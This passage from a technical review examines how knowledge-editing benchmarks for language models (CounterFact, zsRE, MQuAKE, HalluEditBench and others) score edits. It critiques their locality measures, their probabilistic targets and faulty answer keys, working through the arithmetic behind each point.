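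Edits can also change how a model weighs evidence about facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passages that agreed or disagreed with answers it remembered. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, Anand measured how strongly the model preferred the alternative answer to the remembered one:

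$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q, c).$$

After 1,000 cautious LoRA edits, the model's score on a general multiple-choice exam did not change. But when passages made plainly false claims about unedited facts, the model's preference between the passage and its stored answer varied 36 percent less from fact to fact, so it distinguished less between cases. Random weight changes of the same size reduced this spread by only 2 percent. In a harder test, the model received correct, outdated and misleading documents together, and its accuracy fell from 59 to 47 percent. Its predictions of ordinary text also got worse, so the edits had done some general damage that did not show up in the exam score. An editor who sets targets only for individual facts would miss this change, because it affects how much the model learns from what it reads next.

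### A tendency scored as a rule

Some benchmarks avoid target probabilities by treating a likely consequence as certain. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, used software to find patterns in DBpedia, a public database extracted from Wikipedia, and had a language model turn them into test questions. One of their rules is

$$\text{spouse}(X,Y) \wedge \text{citizenship}(X,Z) \Rightarrow \text{nationality}(Y,Z).$$

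In their example, an edit changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from the United Kingdom to Australia. By this rule, the edited model should give her husband's nationality as Australian.

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues write that spouses "typically" share citizenship, but their scoring doesn't account for exceptions. Their consistency measure gives each rule a 1 or 0, depending on whether the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original model gave the old one. Each generated question also has a confidence score, but this rates how well the answer fits the supporting text, not how often the rule is true.

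A better target would start from the share of married couples who have the same nationality. That suits a husband about whom the model knows nothing else, but it would be wrong for most famous people. Hobson's second husband was John Profumo, a British government minister, and the evidence for his nationality doesn't depend on hers. If she had become Australian late in life, that would be no reason to doubt that he had always been British.

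The reported results are also hard to interpret because many of the generated questions probably don't depend on the edits. With constrained fine-tuning, GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answers on edited facts, and only 0.5 on the generated questions. A method called Knowledge Neurons showed the opposite pattern on GPT-2 XL, with 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the generated questions. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this as a sign that Knowledge Neurons generalises well, but a model that hasn't learned an edit can't infer anything from it. One of their sample questions asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, and its answer, "author", comes from existing entries in the database.

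### Choosing the Bayesian agent

Probabilities would suit uncertain consequences better than rules, but the right probability depends on the Bayesian agent used to calculate it. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is one of many possible designs. It is given the dependencies between relations in advance, while another agent might have to infer them from the data. It also treats every school separately, while another might use data about Yale graduates to make predictions about Harvard graduates.

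Even the starting counts can change the target considerably. Suppose the earlier example had 1,000 possible schools instead of ten, with everything else the same. An edit with weight 1,000 would then raise the new school's probability to only 0.498, and the target for "architect" would be 0.374 instead of 0.688. Raising the new school's probability to 0.95 would bring the target to 0.6675, but this requires a weight of 19,170, compared with 360 when there are ten schools.

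A more important choice is whether to count direct evidence about a person. The agent predicts a person's occupation only from their likely schools, and ignores sentences in the corpus that state the occupation directly. This is correct in the artificial world, where the program that generated the corpus picked the occupation in each of those sentences at random from the occupations of the school's graduates. But a real person has an actual occupation, and ten reports that someone is a carpenter are good evidence that they are one, wherever they studied.

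Suppose a different agent assumes that each person has one true occupation out of ten. Each sentence names it 60 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. Six of ten sentences call someone a carpenter and none call them an architect. An edit then gives this person a school where 70 percent of graduates are architects and 5 percent are carpenters. The odds of carpenter against architect are

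$$\frac{0.05}{0.70} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4/9}\right)^{6} \approx 430{,}000,$$

so this agent remains almost certain that the person is a carpenter. By its standard, a model that kept its old answer after the edit would be right, and the 1 percent accuracy that Hase and colleagues report would not show a failure to reason about real people. It does show that the edited model failed to follow the dependencies built into its own training data.

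An editor can make this choice visible by publishing the agent (including its prior, its dependencies and the weight of each edit) along with the targets. Computing each target with several reasonable agents would show which questions are safe to score. Where the agents roughly agree, the range of their probabilities can serve as the answer key. For the carpenter, one agent assigns "architect" a probability of about two-thirds and the other assigns it almost zero, so the question has no settled answer until the editor specifies what counts as evidence.

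## Deciding what must stay the same

A locality test requires first choosing the questions whose answers should stay the same, and then measuring whether the edited model still gives those answers. These steps are easy to confuse, and a mistake in either can make a good edit look harmful or hide real damage.

Researchers also disagree on how to measure preservation. On zsRE, *MetaKE* counts an answer as preserved if the edited model's top prediction matches the unedited model's. Huang and colleagues, who developed JNO, compare the edited model's prediction with the dataset's answer. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes the reference as the dataset's answer in one sentence and the unedited model's answer in the next, as if the two were always the same.

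If a locality test compares a model's answers with its own earlier answers, an unedited model scores 100 by definition. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Beyond Local Edits* (2026), however, an unedited LLaMA3 scored 32.0 on zsRE locality, and editing it with MEMIT raised the score to 32.9. An unedited model preserves all of its answers, so that score must depend on something besides preservation.

### Which answers count as unrelated

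Hase and colleagues note that earlier work sorted other facts into "entailed" and "neutral", or "in-scope" and "out-of-scope". Two categories are enough for logical consequences, but not for facts linked by probability, such as birthplace and citizenship. An edit $e$ is strictly irrelevant to an answer $a$ only if $P(a \mid e) = P(a)$, and few answers pass that test. For example, if the Eiffel Tower had always been in Rome, encyclopedias would have been badly wrong, which would be a reason to trust them slightly less about everything else.

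An editor therefore needs a tolerance, such as

$$|P(a \mid e) - P(a)| \leq \varepsilon,$$

and has to choose $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.01, a person's citizenship would rarely count as unrelated to their birthplace. With a tolerance of 0.5, it often would. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, include a tolerance in their definition of preservation, but it limits how far the model's output may move, whether or not the edit is a reason for it to move. In practice they replace the limit with a penalty on drift.

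Meng and colleagues used questions about close neighbours in CounterFact because randomly chosen questions rarely reveal damage. But the answers to questions about close neighbours are also the most likely to change for good reason. If all a model knows about Mike is that he works with Watts Humphrey, then news that Humphrey works elsewhere should change its answer about Mike's employer.

Some researchers give a language model written rules for choosing the questions. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) prompts a model for three questions about the same entity or location as the edit. For an edit to the British head of state, the suggested topics are geography, currency or history. The questions must avoid changes of political office, because other edits in the same batch may affect them, and must test common knowledge that the edited model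 probably had before the edit. These rules are sensible, but a question about whose portrait is on new British coins would satisfy all of them even though its answer depends on the head of state.

Huang and colleagues ask a model to list relations that are logically independent of the edited one. For an edit that replaces Joe Biden with Donald Trump as US president, the facts to preserve include the country's capital, currency, continent and language. The listed language, English, is still correct. But in March 2025 Trump signed an order making English the official language of the United States, which had never had one at the federal level. Because of the new president, the answer to a slightly different question, whether the country has an official language, has changed.

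A language model checked samples of these lists and judged 96.8 percent of the preserved facts for RippleEdits valid. It was told to check whether a fact is independent of the edit's logical consequences, so it could approve a fact that the edit makes less likely. Mistakes in the lists also affect the edits, since JNO uses the lists to plan changes. When Huang and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the listed facts with facts from other requests, relation specificity on LLaMA3 fell from 72.4 to 63.9.

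### Reference answers and their faults

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, by Liu and colleagues, examines the second step, measurement, and describes two common types of score. The first compares the edited model's output with a reference answer, such as "Hugo Weaving" for "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?" Exact-answer accuracy requires every token to be the model's top choice, while token accuracy gives credit for each correct token.

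The second type is the looser rule used with CounterFact, which compares the probabilities of two answers. In one example, an edit changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mike also works at the Illinois Institute, and his employer should stay the same. The model passes if it still gives the Illinois Institute a higher probability than the Massachusetts Institute as the answer to "Where does Mike work?"

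Liu and colleagues find three faults in these scores. One is that the reference answer may differ from the model's output before the edit. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have output "MIT" where the dataset has the full name.

Another fault of token accuracy is that it gives credit for parts of an answer that are predictable whatever the question. The model sees the earlier words of the correct answer when it predicts each next word, and after "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are likely to follow.

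The last fault is that each question gets only a pass or a fail. Suppose the model's probability for the Illinois Institute falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and its probability for the Massachusetts Institute rises from 0.01 to 0.3. The model still passes the comparison, although its answer about Mike has become much less certain.

To see how common these problems are, Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any edit. They sampled 2,000 locality questions from each dataset, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-5-nano judge whether each response agreed with the reference. They then calculated the usual scores separately for the responses that agreed and those that didn't. All figures are percentages.

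| Questions | Share of sample | Exact answer | Token accuracy | Old answer preferred to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, model agrees | 33 | 0.5 | 40.6 | n/a |
| zsRE, model disagrees | 67 | 0.0 | 37.6 | n/a |
| CounterFact, model agrees | 51 | 35.7 | n/a | 97.6 |
| CounterFact, model disagrees | 49 | 0.0 | n/a | 81.2 |

Two-thirds of the zsRE questions therefore tested whether the model had kept knowledge it didn't have. Even when it knew the answer, it produced the exact reference only once in 200 questions, probably because chat models tend to reply in sentences. Token accuracy was almost as high for facts the model didn't know as for those it did, so it is a poor measure of what the model knows.

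The 81.2 percent figure is less damning, because a model that can't name the city where a Turkish charity has its headquarters can still reasonably rank Ankara above Glasgow. An edit could damage that partial knowledge.

### Comparing the model with itself

Liu and colleagues propose doing without reference answers and comparing the model's output before and after the edit. Let $p$ and $p^*$ be the probabilities that the unedited and edited models assign to each possible next token $v$ at the end of the question. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

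$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{p^*(v)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and grows as the edited model gives less probability to tokens that the original favoured. Because the size of a divergence is hard to interpret, they also report the overlap between the two models' $k$ most probable tokens:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k(q, \theta) \cap S_k(q, \theta^*)|}{k}.$$

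Here $S_k$ is the set of those tokens for a question $q$, and $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the weights before and after the edit. When $k = 1$, the average overlap is the share of questions whose top token stayed the same.

They tested the measures by making 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varying $\lambda$, the weight on preserving other knowledge. A lower $\lambda$ lets the edits disturb the model more. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with MEMIT's usual setting in the third row.

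| $\lambda$ | CounterFact: old answer preferred | CounterFact: divergence | CounterFact: same top token | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: divergence | zsRE: same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| $1.5 \times 10^6$ | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| $1.5 \times 10^4$ | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| $1.5 \times 10^2$ | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

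On CounterFact, the usual score moved by less than three points while the top token changed on a quarter of the questions. On zsRE, token accuracy rose as the model drifted further from its original behaviour. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared ten editing methods. AdaEdit had the highest token accuracy on zsRE, at 48.0 percent, but kept the same top token on only 13.8 percent of the questions.

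They slightly overstate their criticism of the old scores in places. They say these scores correlate weakly with the strength of preservation. But on CounterFact the two-answer comparison ranked the settings almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), and for Qwen2.5-7B it ranked them perfectly and moved by 17 points. Its main problem on Llama was low sensitivity.

They also report almost no correlation (−0.09) between the old scores' rankings of the ten methods on the two datasets. That figure compares two different measures, the two-answer score on CounterFact and token accuracy on zsRE. Exact-answer accuracy, which is available on both datasets, had a correlation of 0.28, still far below the 0.97 for the share of unchanged top tokens.

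The new measures also have a weakness, because they use only the first token of the response. A model that used to write "MIT" and now writes "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" fails the top-token test, although the fact is the same. This may account for some of the change on zsRE. Exact-answer accuracy there rose from 0.2 to 5.2 percent after the edits at the usual setting, which suggests that thousands of short answers had taught the model to reply with a bare name. Comparing the ten most probable tokens reduces the problem, and this overlap was 70.3 percent on zsRE at the usual setting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first token doesn't capture a whole response.

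Using the model's own answers as the reference can reveal failures that efficacy does not measure. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 edits from CounterFact to the same Llama model. With two fine-tuning methods, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, the edited model gave about 99.8 percent of the requested answers but kept less than 2 percent of the answers that should have stayed the same. With their own method, KLOD, it kept 44.8 percent with almost the same efficacy, though generality was lower (47.4 percent, compared with 55.8 percent for LocFT-BF).

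KLOD also shows why no editor can penalise every change. At the position where the model gives the edited answer, a penalty on the full divergence would work against the edit itself. Jeong and colleagues therefore leave out the requested token $y$ and rescale the other probabilities:

$$q_\theta(v) = \frac{p_\theta(v)}{1 - p_\theta(y)}, \qquad v \neq y.$$

They then penalise changes in $q_\theta$, so the new answer can become more probable while the alternatives keep their relative probabilities. A locality score must similarly exempt the edit's consequences, but a divergence can't do this.

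### A justified change scored as damage

Suppose an editor corrects a musician's birthplace from Toronto to Chicago, and the locality list contains two questions about the musician. The first asks for the musician's citizenship, and the unedited model assigns probability 0.9 to Canadian and 0.1 to American. The second asks which instrument the musician plays, and the model assigns 0.9 to the cello and 0.1 to the violin. The editor judges that, given the new birthplace, the probability of American citizenship should be 0.8. The probabilities for the instrument should stay the same.

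Of three edited models, Model A keeps both old answers, Model B changes the citizenship as it should, and Model C keeps the old citizenship but now answers that the musician plays the violin. The divergences below use natural logarithms and are averages over the two questions.

| | Probability of American | Probability of cello | Same top answer | Divergence from old answers | Divergence from intended answers |
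|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 of 2 | 0.57 | 1.25 |

For Model B, the divergence on the citizenship question is

$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.15,$$

and averaging it with zero for the instrument gives 0.57. Model C has the same divergence on the other question. By Liu and colleagues' measures, the model that reasoned correctly and the model that forgot the cello are equally damaged, and the model that ignored the evidence is perfect.

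Liu and colleagues could reply that the citizenship question should never have been on the list, since their definition covers only questions "whose knowledge needs to be preserved". That is a fair defence of the formula, but it makes the score depend on how well the questions were chosen, and they took their lists from zsRE and CounterFact. A reader can look at a reference answer, see what the designer expected and object to it, but can't tell from a divergence that a question doesn't belong on the list.

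Their experiments can't settle this either. They judged each measure by how closely it tracked MEMIT's preservation penalty, which grows with any change to the stored values for a background sample of text. A measure that tracks the penalty well is a good measure of change, but the penalty doesn't separate wrongful changes from justified ones.

As the last column of the table suggests, an editor could repair this by giving each question a target distribution $t_q$ and scoring $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t_q \,\|\, p^*_q)$. For an unrelated question, the target is the unedited model's own output, which gives Liu and colleagues' measure as a special case. For a linked question, someone has to supply the target credence. If nobody can, the question is undetermined and belongs in neither list.

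### Edits that spread too far or not far enough

An edit over-spreads when it changes answers that should stay the same, and under-spreads when it fails to update the consequences of the edited fact. Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-J showed that the same method can do both.

Huang and colleagues count a fact as lost only if the model gave the right answer before the edit and doesn't afterwards. This avoids one of the faults above, because facts the model never knew can't count against the edit. GLAME, a method that uses a knowledge graph, made the largest share of the required changes (68.2 percent) and also lost the fewest facts (54.5 percent), which a simple trade-off wouldn't predict. Losses were more common where the facts to be preserved were close together inside the model, although Huang and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation.

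Some of an edit's effects on other prompts may spread through similar wording instead of related meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing changed a model's top prediction on 56.6 percent of prompts with similar wording and 49.3 percent of prompts with dissimilar wording.

*KnowledgeSmith* examines whether general facts behave differently from specific ones. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4o arrange knowledge of biology, economics, history and physics into three levels, from broad "root" concepts down to specific "leaf" facts. They applied AlphaEdit to facts at each level in 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they also used an unlearning method, which is meant to remove knowledge.

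They report that specific facts were easier to change. Edits to leaf facts could reach near-perfect accuracy with few examples, while edits to root concepts levelled off at a lower accuracy. Extra tests with another method, MEND, showed a similar order but much weaker results. After 1,000 training examples in biology, accuracy was 38.9 percent for root facts and 46.2 percent for leaf facts. With 10,000 examples, it fell to 20.3 percent for root facts and 40.5 percent for leaf facts. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, and in history MEND did not get above 15.3 percent at any level.

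The levels are not clearly separated. One sample root question is "When was the DNA double helix discovered?", but the prompt for writing leaf questions uses the same fact, that Watson and Crick discovered the structure in 1953. Some of the difference between levels may therefore come from how GPT-4o phrased the questions.

Luo and colleagues also conclude that editing tends to over-spread, while unlearning tends to under-spread. They define over-spreading as the average change in the model's output on related questions, which would already count justified changes as damage. In the experiments they use a substitute:

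$$\text{over-spreading} \approx 1 - \text{accuracy on multi-hop questions}.$$

Multi-hop questions test whether the model has carried the edit through to its consequences, and *KnowledgeSmith* lists them among the questions whose answers should change. A model that learned only the edited fact would do badly on them and so get a high score for over-spreading, even though it had spread the edit too little. The paper is also inconsistent about where over-spreading is worst, naming the higher levels in its introduction and the lower levels in its results section.

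Better evidence comes from their tests with open-ended questions, which GPT-4o graded. Over-spreading appeared in 35 percent of the observed failures after editing and 15 percent after unlearning. The examples are clearly mistakes, and recognizing them doesn't require a theory of belief revision. One edit to the date of the Declaration of Independence also changed the date of the Constitution, and an edit to the year of general relativity also changed the year of special relativity.

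### Checking beyond the written questions

A model can pass every question on a list and still have lost something that isn't on it. Huang and colleagues argue formally that two edits can have identical effects on every listed fact and different effects on an unlisted one, so no finite list can show that unlisted facts are unchanged without a further assumption about how the facts are connected.

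*Beyond Local Edits* tries to cover more ground without writing more questions. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Liu, Chen and colleagues add random noise to the embeddings of the edited prompt, either to the subject, to the relation or to every token. From 2,000 CounterFact prompts they make 6,000 altered inputs, which they feed to the model before and after the edit. The score is the cosine similarity between the two final internal states,

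$$\mathrm{ES} = \cos(h_{\text{pre}}, h_{\text{post}}),$$

which they multiply by 100. They calculate a second score in the same way from 5,000 ordinary text prompts related to the edited facts.

The results for LLaMA3 after 1,000 edits show that the new scores don't simply repeat the old one.

| Method | Generality | CounterFact locality | Stability, altered inputs | Stability, related text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
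| ROME | 70.6 | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 90.3 | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 91.8 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| EVK-Edit | 90.4 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

AlphaEdit scores seven points higher than MEMIT on ordinary locality, but the two score almost the same on the altered inputs. EVK-Edit is AlphaEdit with an added penalty for changing the model's output on such inputs. It has the best locality and stability scores in the table.

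Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks overestimate how robust editing methods are, because methods with efficacy above 90 percent get much lower stability scores. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because efficacy is the share of edits that succeed and stability is a cosine similarity. A stability score of 0.83 doesn't mean that the model kept 83 percent of its knowledge.

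The altered inputs also have no known correct answers, since a noisy embedding doesn't correspond to any sentence. The model should give the new answer if the noise is slight, because the input is then close to a rewording of the edited prompt, but it should keep its old answer if the noise is strong enough that the input may be about another subject. The stability score counts a change as drift in both cases. Penalising such changes could therefore suppress some that the editor wants, and EVK-Edit's generality was in fact about one point lower than AlphaEdit's on all three models tested.

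The related text prompts have the same difficulty. Liu, Chen and colleagues chose them partly because they have no definite answers, which makes them unsuitable for an accuracy test. But without a definite answer, nobody knows whether the edited model should write the same thing as before about, for example, the restaurants near a university that has moved to Glasgow.

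## Choosing facts and checking the test questions

Some facts make poor test questions because people can't agree on the right answer, even before any edit. Others are sound on their own but conflict with each other when a benchmark applies hundreds of edits together. In both cases a good edit can fail the test, and the score doesn't show why.

### Facts without a single right answer

Hase and colleagues give three examples from datasets used in editing research. One is "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which is labeled "true" in CommonClaims, a collection of general statements. The claim is vague because it doesn't specify how much money may be left over. Hase and colleagues ask whether it covers someone with $20, $100 or $1,000 left after expenses, and whether those expenses include holidays. Depending on the answers, the claim could be true or false for the same households.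 Defining "paycheck to paycheck" would fix this. For example, a survey could check whether "half of American adults have less than $100 left each month after rent, food and bills", though that claim may well be false.

The second example is a CounterFact prompt about Tom Hanks's profession, with "actor" as the right answer. A Google search lists 13 professions for him. If an edit makes him a lawyer, he might now be a lawyer as well as an actor, or he might never have acted, so the edit doesn't determine whether he still starred in *Forrest Gump*. The looser scoring rule makes this worse because it requires "lawyer" to be more probable than "actor" even though both could be true.

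The third is the claim that Los Angeles is known for its food, which zsRE labels "false". This is largely a matter of opinion, and no definition would make everyone agree. An editor could instead attribute the opinion to a source, as in "This year's edition of the guidebook ranks Los Angeles first for food". That statement can be checked, and the model can learn it without rating the food itself.

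Hase and colleagues think a model should respond to such claims by disputing that they are simply true or false. A benchmark would count that response as a failed edit. They describe the problem as widespread but give examples rather than a count, so readers can't tell from the paper how many published scores it affects.

Two newer benchmarks filter out facts with several answers. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) both drop any pair of subject and relation that has more than one object in Wikidata. Canada's diplomatic relations, for instance, include both India and Greece. The filter misses a fact with several answers if Wikidata lists only one of them, such as one of a person's two professions. It also removes some useful facts. RippleEdits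 deliberately used facts like Prince's siblings to test whether an edit preserves the other right answers. An editor can keep such a fact by stating whether the new answer joins the old ones or replaces them.

### When one edit changes another's answer

Conflicts between edits are harder to spot because each item looks fine when read alone. For example, one item in MQuAKE, the benchmark of multi-step questions, is "Who created the official language of Housemarque's headquarters location?" Housemarque is a games studio in Helsinki, and the item's edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the expected answer is Shakespeare.

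Another item concerns the Finnish politician Matti Vanhanen, who worked in Helsinki. Its edit changes the official language of Helsinki from Finnish to Black Speech, a language J. R. R. Tolkien invented for his novels. If a model receives both edits, the answer to the Housemarque question changes.

| Edits applied | Housemarque's city | Official language there | Creator of that language |
|---|---|---|---|
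| Shakespeare created Finnish | Helsinki | Finnish | Shakespeare |
| The same, and Helsinki's language is Black Speech | Helsinki | Black Speech | Tolkien |

The answer key still gives Shakespeare, so a model that follows both edits is marked wrong, while one that ignores the second edit is marked right. A language model used as a grader may not catch the mistake. Li and colleagues, for example, instruct theirs to treat the reference answers as authoritative and not to dispute them with real-world knowledge. That makes sense for counterfactual edits, but it means someone has to check the answers beforehand.

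Another fault in the Housemarque item is that its answer before any edit, Mikael Agricola, is wrong. Agricola was a sixteenth-century bishop who established written Finnish, but the language, like most, has no single creator.

Some datasets screen for conflicts, but not always for this kind. According to *K-Edit* (2025), no two edits in MultiCounterFact have the same subject and relation, so the dataset can't give Helsinki two different official languages. This restriction would not catch the conflict above, where the two edits have different subjects and contradict each other only through what they imply.

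### The MQuAKE audit

In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted these conflicts in MQuAKE's usual subset of 3,000 items and found that edits from other items invalidated the answers to 998 of them. They removed those items and called the remaining set MQuAKE-2002.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) then audited the whole benchmark in *MQuAKE-Remastered*. Their program checks each question for steps that are unedited in that item but edited in another. In the example, it would flag "What is the official language of Helsinki?" in the Housemarque item. They ran it with different numbers of items chosen at random for editing. The table gives their counts for the 3,000-item subset, with percentages calculated from those counts.

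| Items edited | Unedited items affected | Edited items affected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,013 of 2,900 (69.4%) | 14 of 100 (14.0%) |
| 1,000 | 1,772 of 2,000 (88.6%) | 265 of 1,000 (26.5%) |
| 2,000 | 910 of 1,000 (91.0%) | 619 of 2,000 (31.0%) |
| 3,000 | none left | 998 of 3,000 (33.3%) |

The middle column matters when a benchmark also tests questions that should keep their old answers. For example, one unedited item asks which continent the actor Kamal Haasan's country of citizenship is in, and its answer is Asia. But the edit in another item makes him a citizen of the United States, so the first item's answer should change to North America. In the part of MQuAKE based on real changes, editing 100 items affected 1,421 of the 1,868 items, or 76 percent.

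Zhong, Lu and colleagues give 76 percent as one of their headline figures, but it doesn't apply to most published results. They explain that the original MQuAKE paper and most later ones tested only the edited items. For those papers, the right-hand column applies, and up to a third of the answers were unreliable, with far fewer in small batches. These counts are upper limits on the number of wrong answers, because a changed step doesn't always change the final answer. For example, if an edit changes someone's citizenship from British to French, the answer to a question about the continent is still Europe.

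The audit also found faults within single items. In 672 of the 3,000, all three versions of the question left out a step. One item is meant to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but its first version reads "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?" Editing his employer changes the expected answer, but the question as written doesn't depend on his employer. Zhong, Lu and colleagues detected such gaps by searching each question for synonyms of every relation it should mention. They acknowledge that their synonym lists could not be complete, so some of the 672 items may be sound. Direct contradictions were rare, though three items conflict over whether Nintendo or Fiat makes the Ford Mustang. The audit also found four duplicate items.

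### Repairs and their effect on scores

Zhong, Lu and colleagues settled direct contradictions by majority, so the edited fact about the Mustang is now that Fiat makes it. They replaced the duplicates and had Llama-3.1-405B rewrite every question. For conflicts between items, they wrote a tool that hides the conflicting edits when a method is tested on a given question. For example, it hides the edit about Black Speech when the question is about Housemarque.

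Hiding edits works only for methods that keep them in an external memory, because an edit to a model's weights can't be removed for one question and restored for the next. For methods that change the weights, Zhong, Lu and colleagues selected 6,334 items that don't conflict with one another. Another option would be to keep all the edits and recalculate the answers, which would make Tolkien the right answer to the question about Housemarque. This would be closer to real use, where all of a model's edits apply at once.

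The repairs changed scores considerably. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from two methods, both using Vicuna-7B. MeLLo is the memory-based method from the original MQuAKE paper. GWalk, which Zhong, Lu and colleagues designed, stores edits as a graph of triples.

| Method | False facts, original | False facts, repaired | Real changes, original | Real changes, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
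| MeLLo | 14.4 | 14.6 | 30.8 | 44.4 |
| GWalk | 36.1 | 57.4 | 46.4 | 54.9 |

On the false facts, the repairs doubled the gap between GWalk and MeLLo. MeLLo rarely reached the right answer with or without the repairs, so wrong answer keys barely affected its score. On the real changes, however, MeLLo gained more than GWalk, which doesn't fit Zhong, Lu and colleagues' conclusion that errors in the benchmark hurt strong methods most. That test used every edit, which leaves only one conflict, so the gains there probably come from the rewritten questions. Only 233 of the 1,868 items (12.5 percent) had a missing step, but MeLLo's score rose by 13.5 points, so clearer wording must have helped on some of the other questions too.

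A second experiment separated the repairs, using GWalk with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the false facts. These scores cover both edited and unedited items.

| Repair | 100 items edited | 1,000 items edited | 3,000 items edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 42.7 | 39.6 |
| Conflicts among edited items | 46.8 | 53.3 | 71.4 |
| Conflicts with unedited items | 71.2 | 61.7 | 39.9 |
| Missing steps in questions | 49.3 | 47.2 | 45.1 |
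| All repairs | 76.8 | 75.0 | 71.5 |

The pattern matches the audit, since each repair helps most where the fault it fixes is most common. But the jump from 39.6 to 71.4 is suspiciously large, because it amounts to about 954 more correct answers and only 998 items had a conflict to repair. If the other answers stayed the same, GWalk got nearly all the repaired questions right but at most 59 percent of the rest. Hiding edits may therefore have made the questions easier as well as corrected the answer key.

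MQuAKE-2002 raises a similar doubt, because removing questions with conflicts also removed many of the harder ones. Longer chains have more steps that another edit can change, so the average number of steps fell from 3.0 in the original 3,000 items to 2.7 in the 2,002 without conflicts. With all edits applied, DeepEdit on GPT-3.5 scored 38.0 percent on the original set and 53.7 percent on the smaller one, while MeLLo went from 20.0 to 25.1 percent. The shorter chains probably account for part of the rise.

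In 2024, MQuAKE's creators released a corrected subset that resolves the conflicts among edited items. Zhong, Lu and colleagues still found 633 questions with missing steps and 17 duplicates in this subset. Researchers still use it, as in *HyperPatch* (2026). Its scores are more trustworthy than the early ones, but a method can still lose points for answering a question as written.

### Installing falsehoods and correcting errors

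A test edit may measure the wrong ability even if its answer key is perfect. Most benchmarks replace true answers with false ones, whereas people who edit a model usually want to correct its errors. Hase and colleagues argue that a method's success at inserting false answers doesn't show how well it will correct errors.

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of edit on zsRE. Edits succeeded 97.4 percent of the time when the new answer was one of the model's runner-up answers, and 94.5 percent of the time when it was the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. The models were small by today's standards, and the difference is only three points. The comparison is also weak evidence about CounterFact, whose false answers are harder to install than a runner-up.

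In the same paper, a model gave the same answer to a reworded zsRE question 92 percent of the time when its original answer was correct, but only 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Many errors are therefore closer to unstable guesses than to firm false beliefs, and correcting one is more like adding a missing fact than replacing a stored one.

Counterfactual edits often replace well-documented facts. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, found that the subject and old object appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles for 38 percent of MQuAKE's counterfactual edits and 10 percent of CounterFact's. Real errors, by contrast, are more common on obscure facts, as Thede and colleagues found when they compared five models' accuracy with how often the names in a question occur in a large body of training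 text. A counterfactual edit may therefore be harder than a correction, because it contradicts something the model has read many times, or easier, because the model already has a stable fact to overwrite. Either way, a score on counterfactual edits doesn't predict success at correction.

### HalluEditBench

HalluEditBench, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, tests correction directly by first checking that the model is wrong. They collected 143,557 triples from Wikidata on 26 topics, removed those with several answers, and turned the rest into questions. Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B each answered between 12,619 and 14,366 of these wrongly. The benchmark uses about 2,000 of those wrong answers per model, so efficacy before editing is zero by design. GPT-4o wrote the further test questions, and the researchers inspected them by hand.

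They run this check because models can already answer many of the questions in older datasets. The table shows the accuracy of Llama2-7B in percent. FT-M is a version of fine-tuning that trains only on the answer, not the question.

| | WikiData-recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 47.4 | 37.5 | 61.4 |
| MEMIT | 97.1 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

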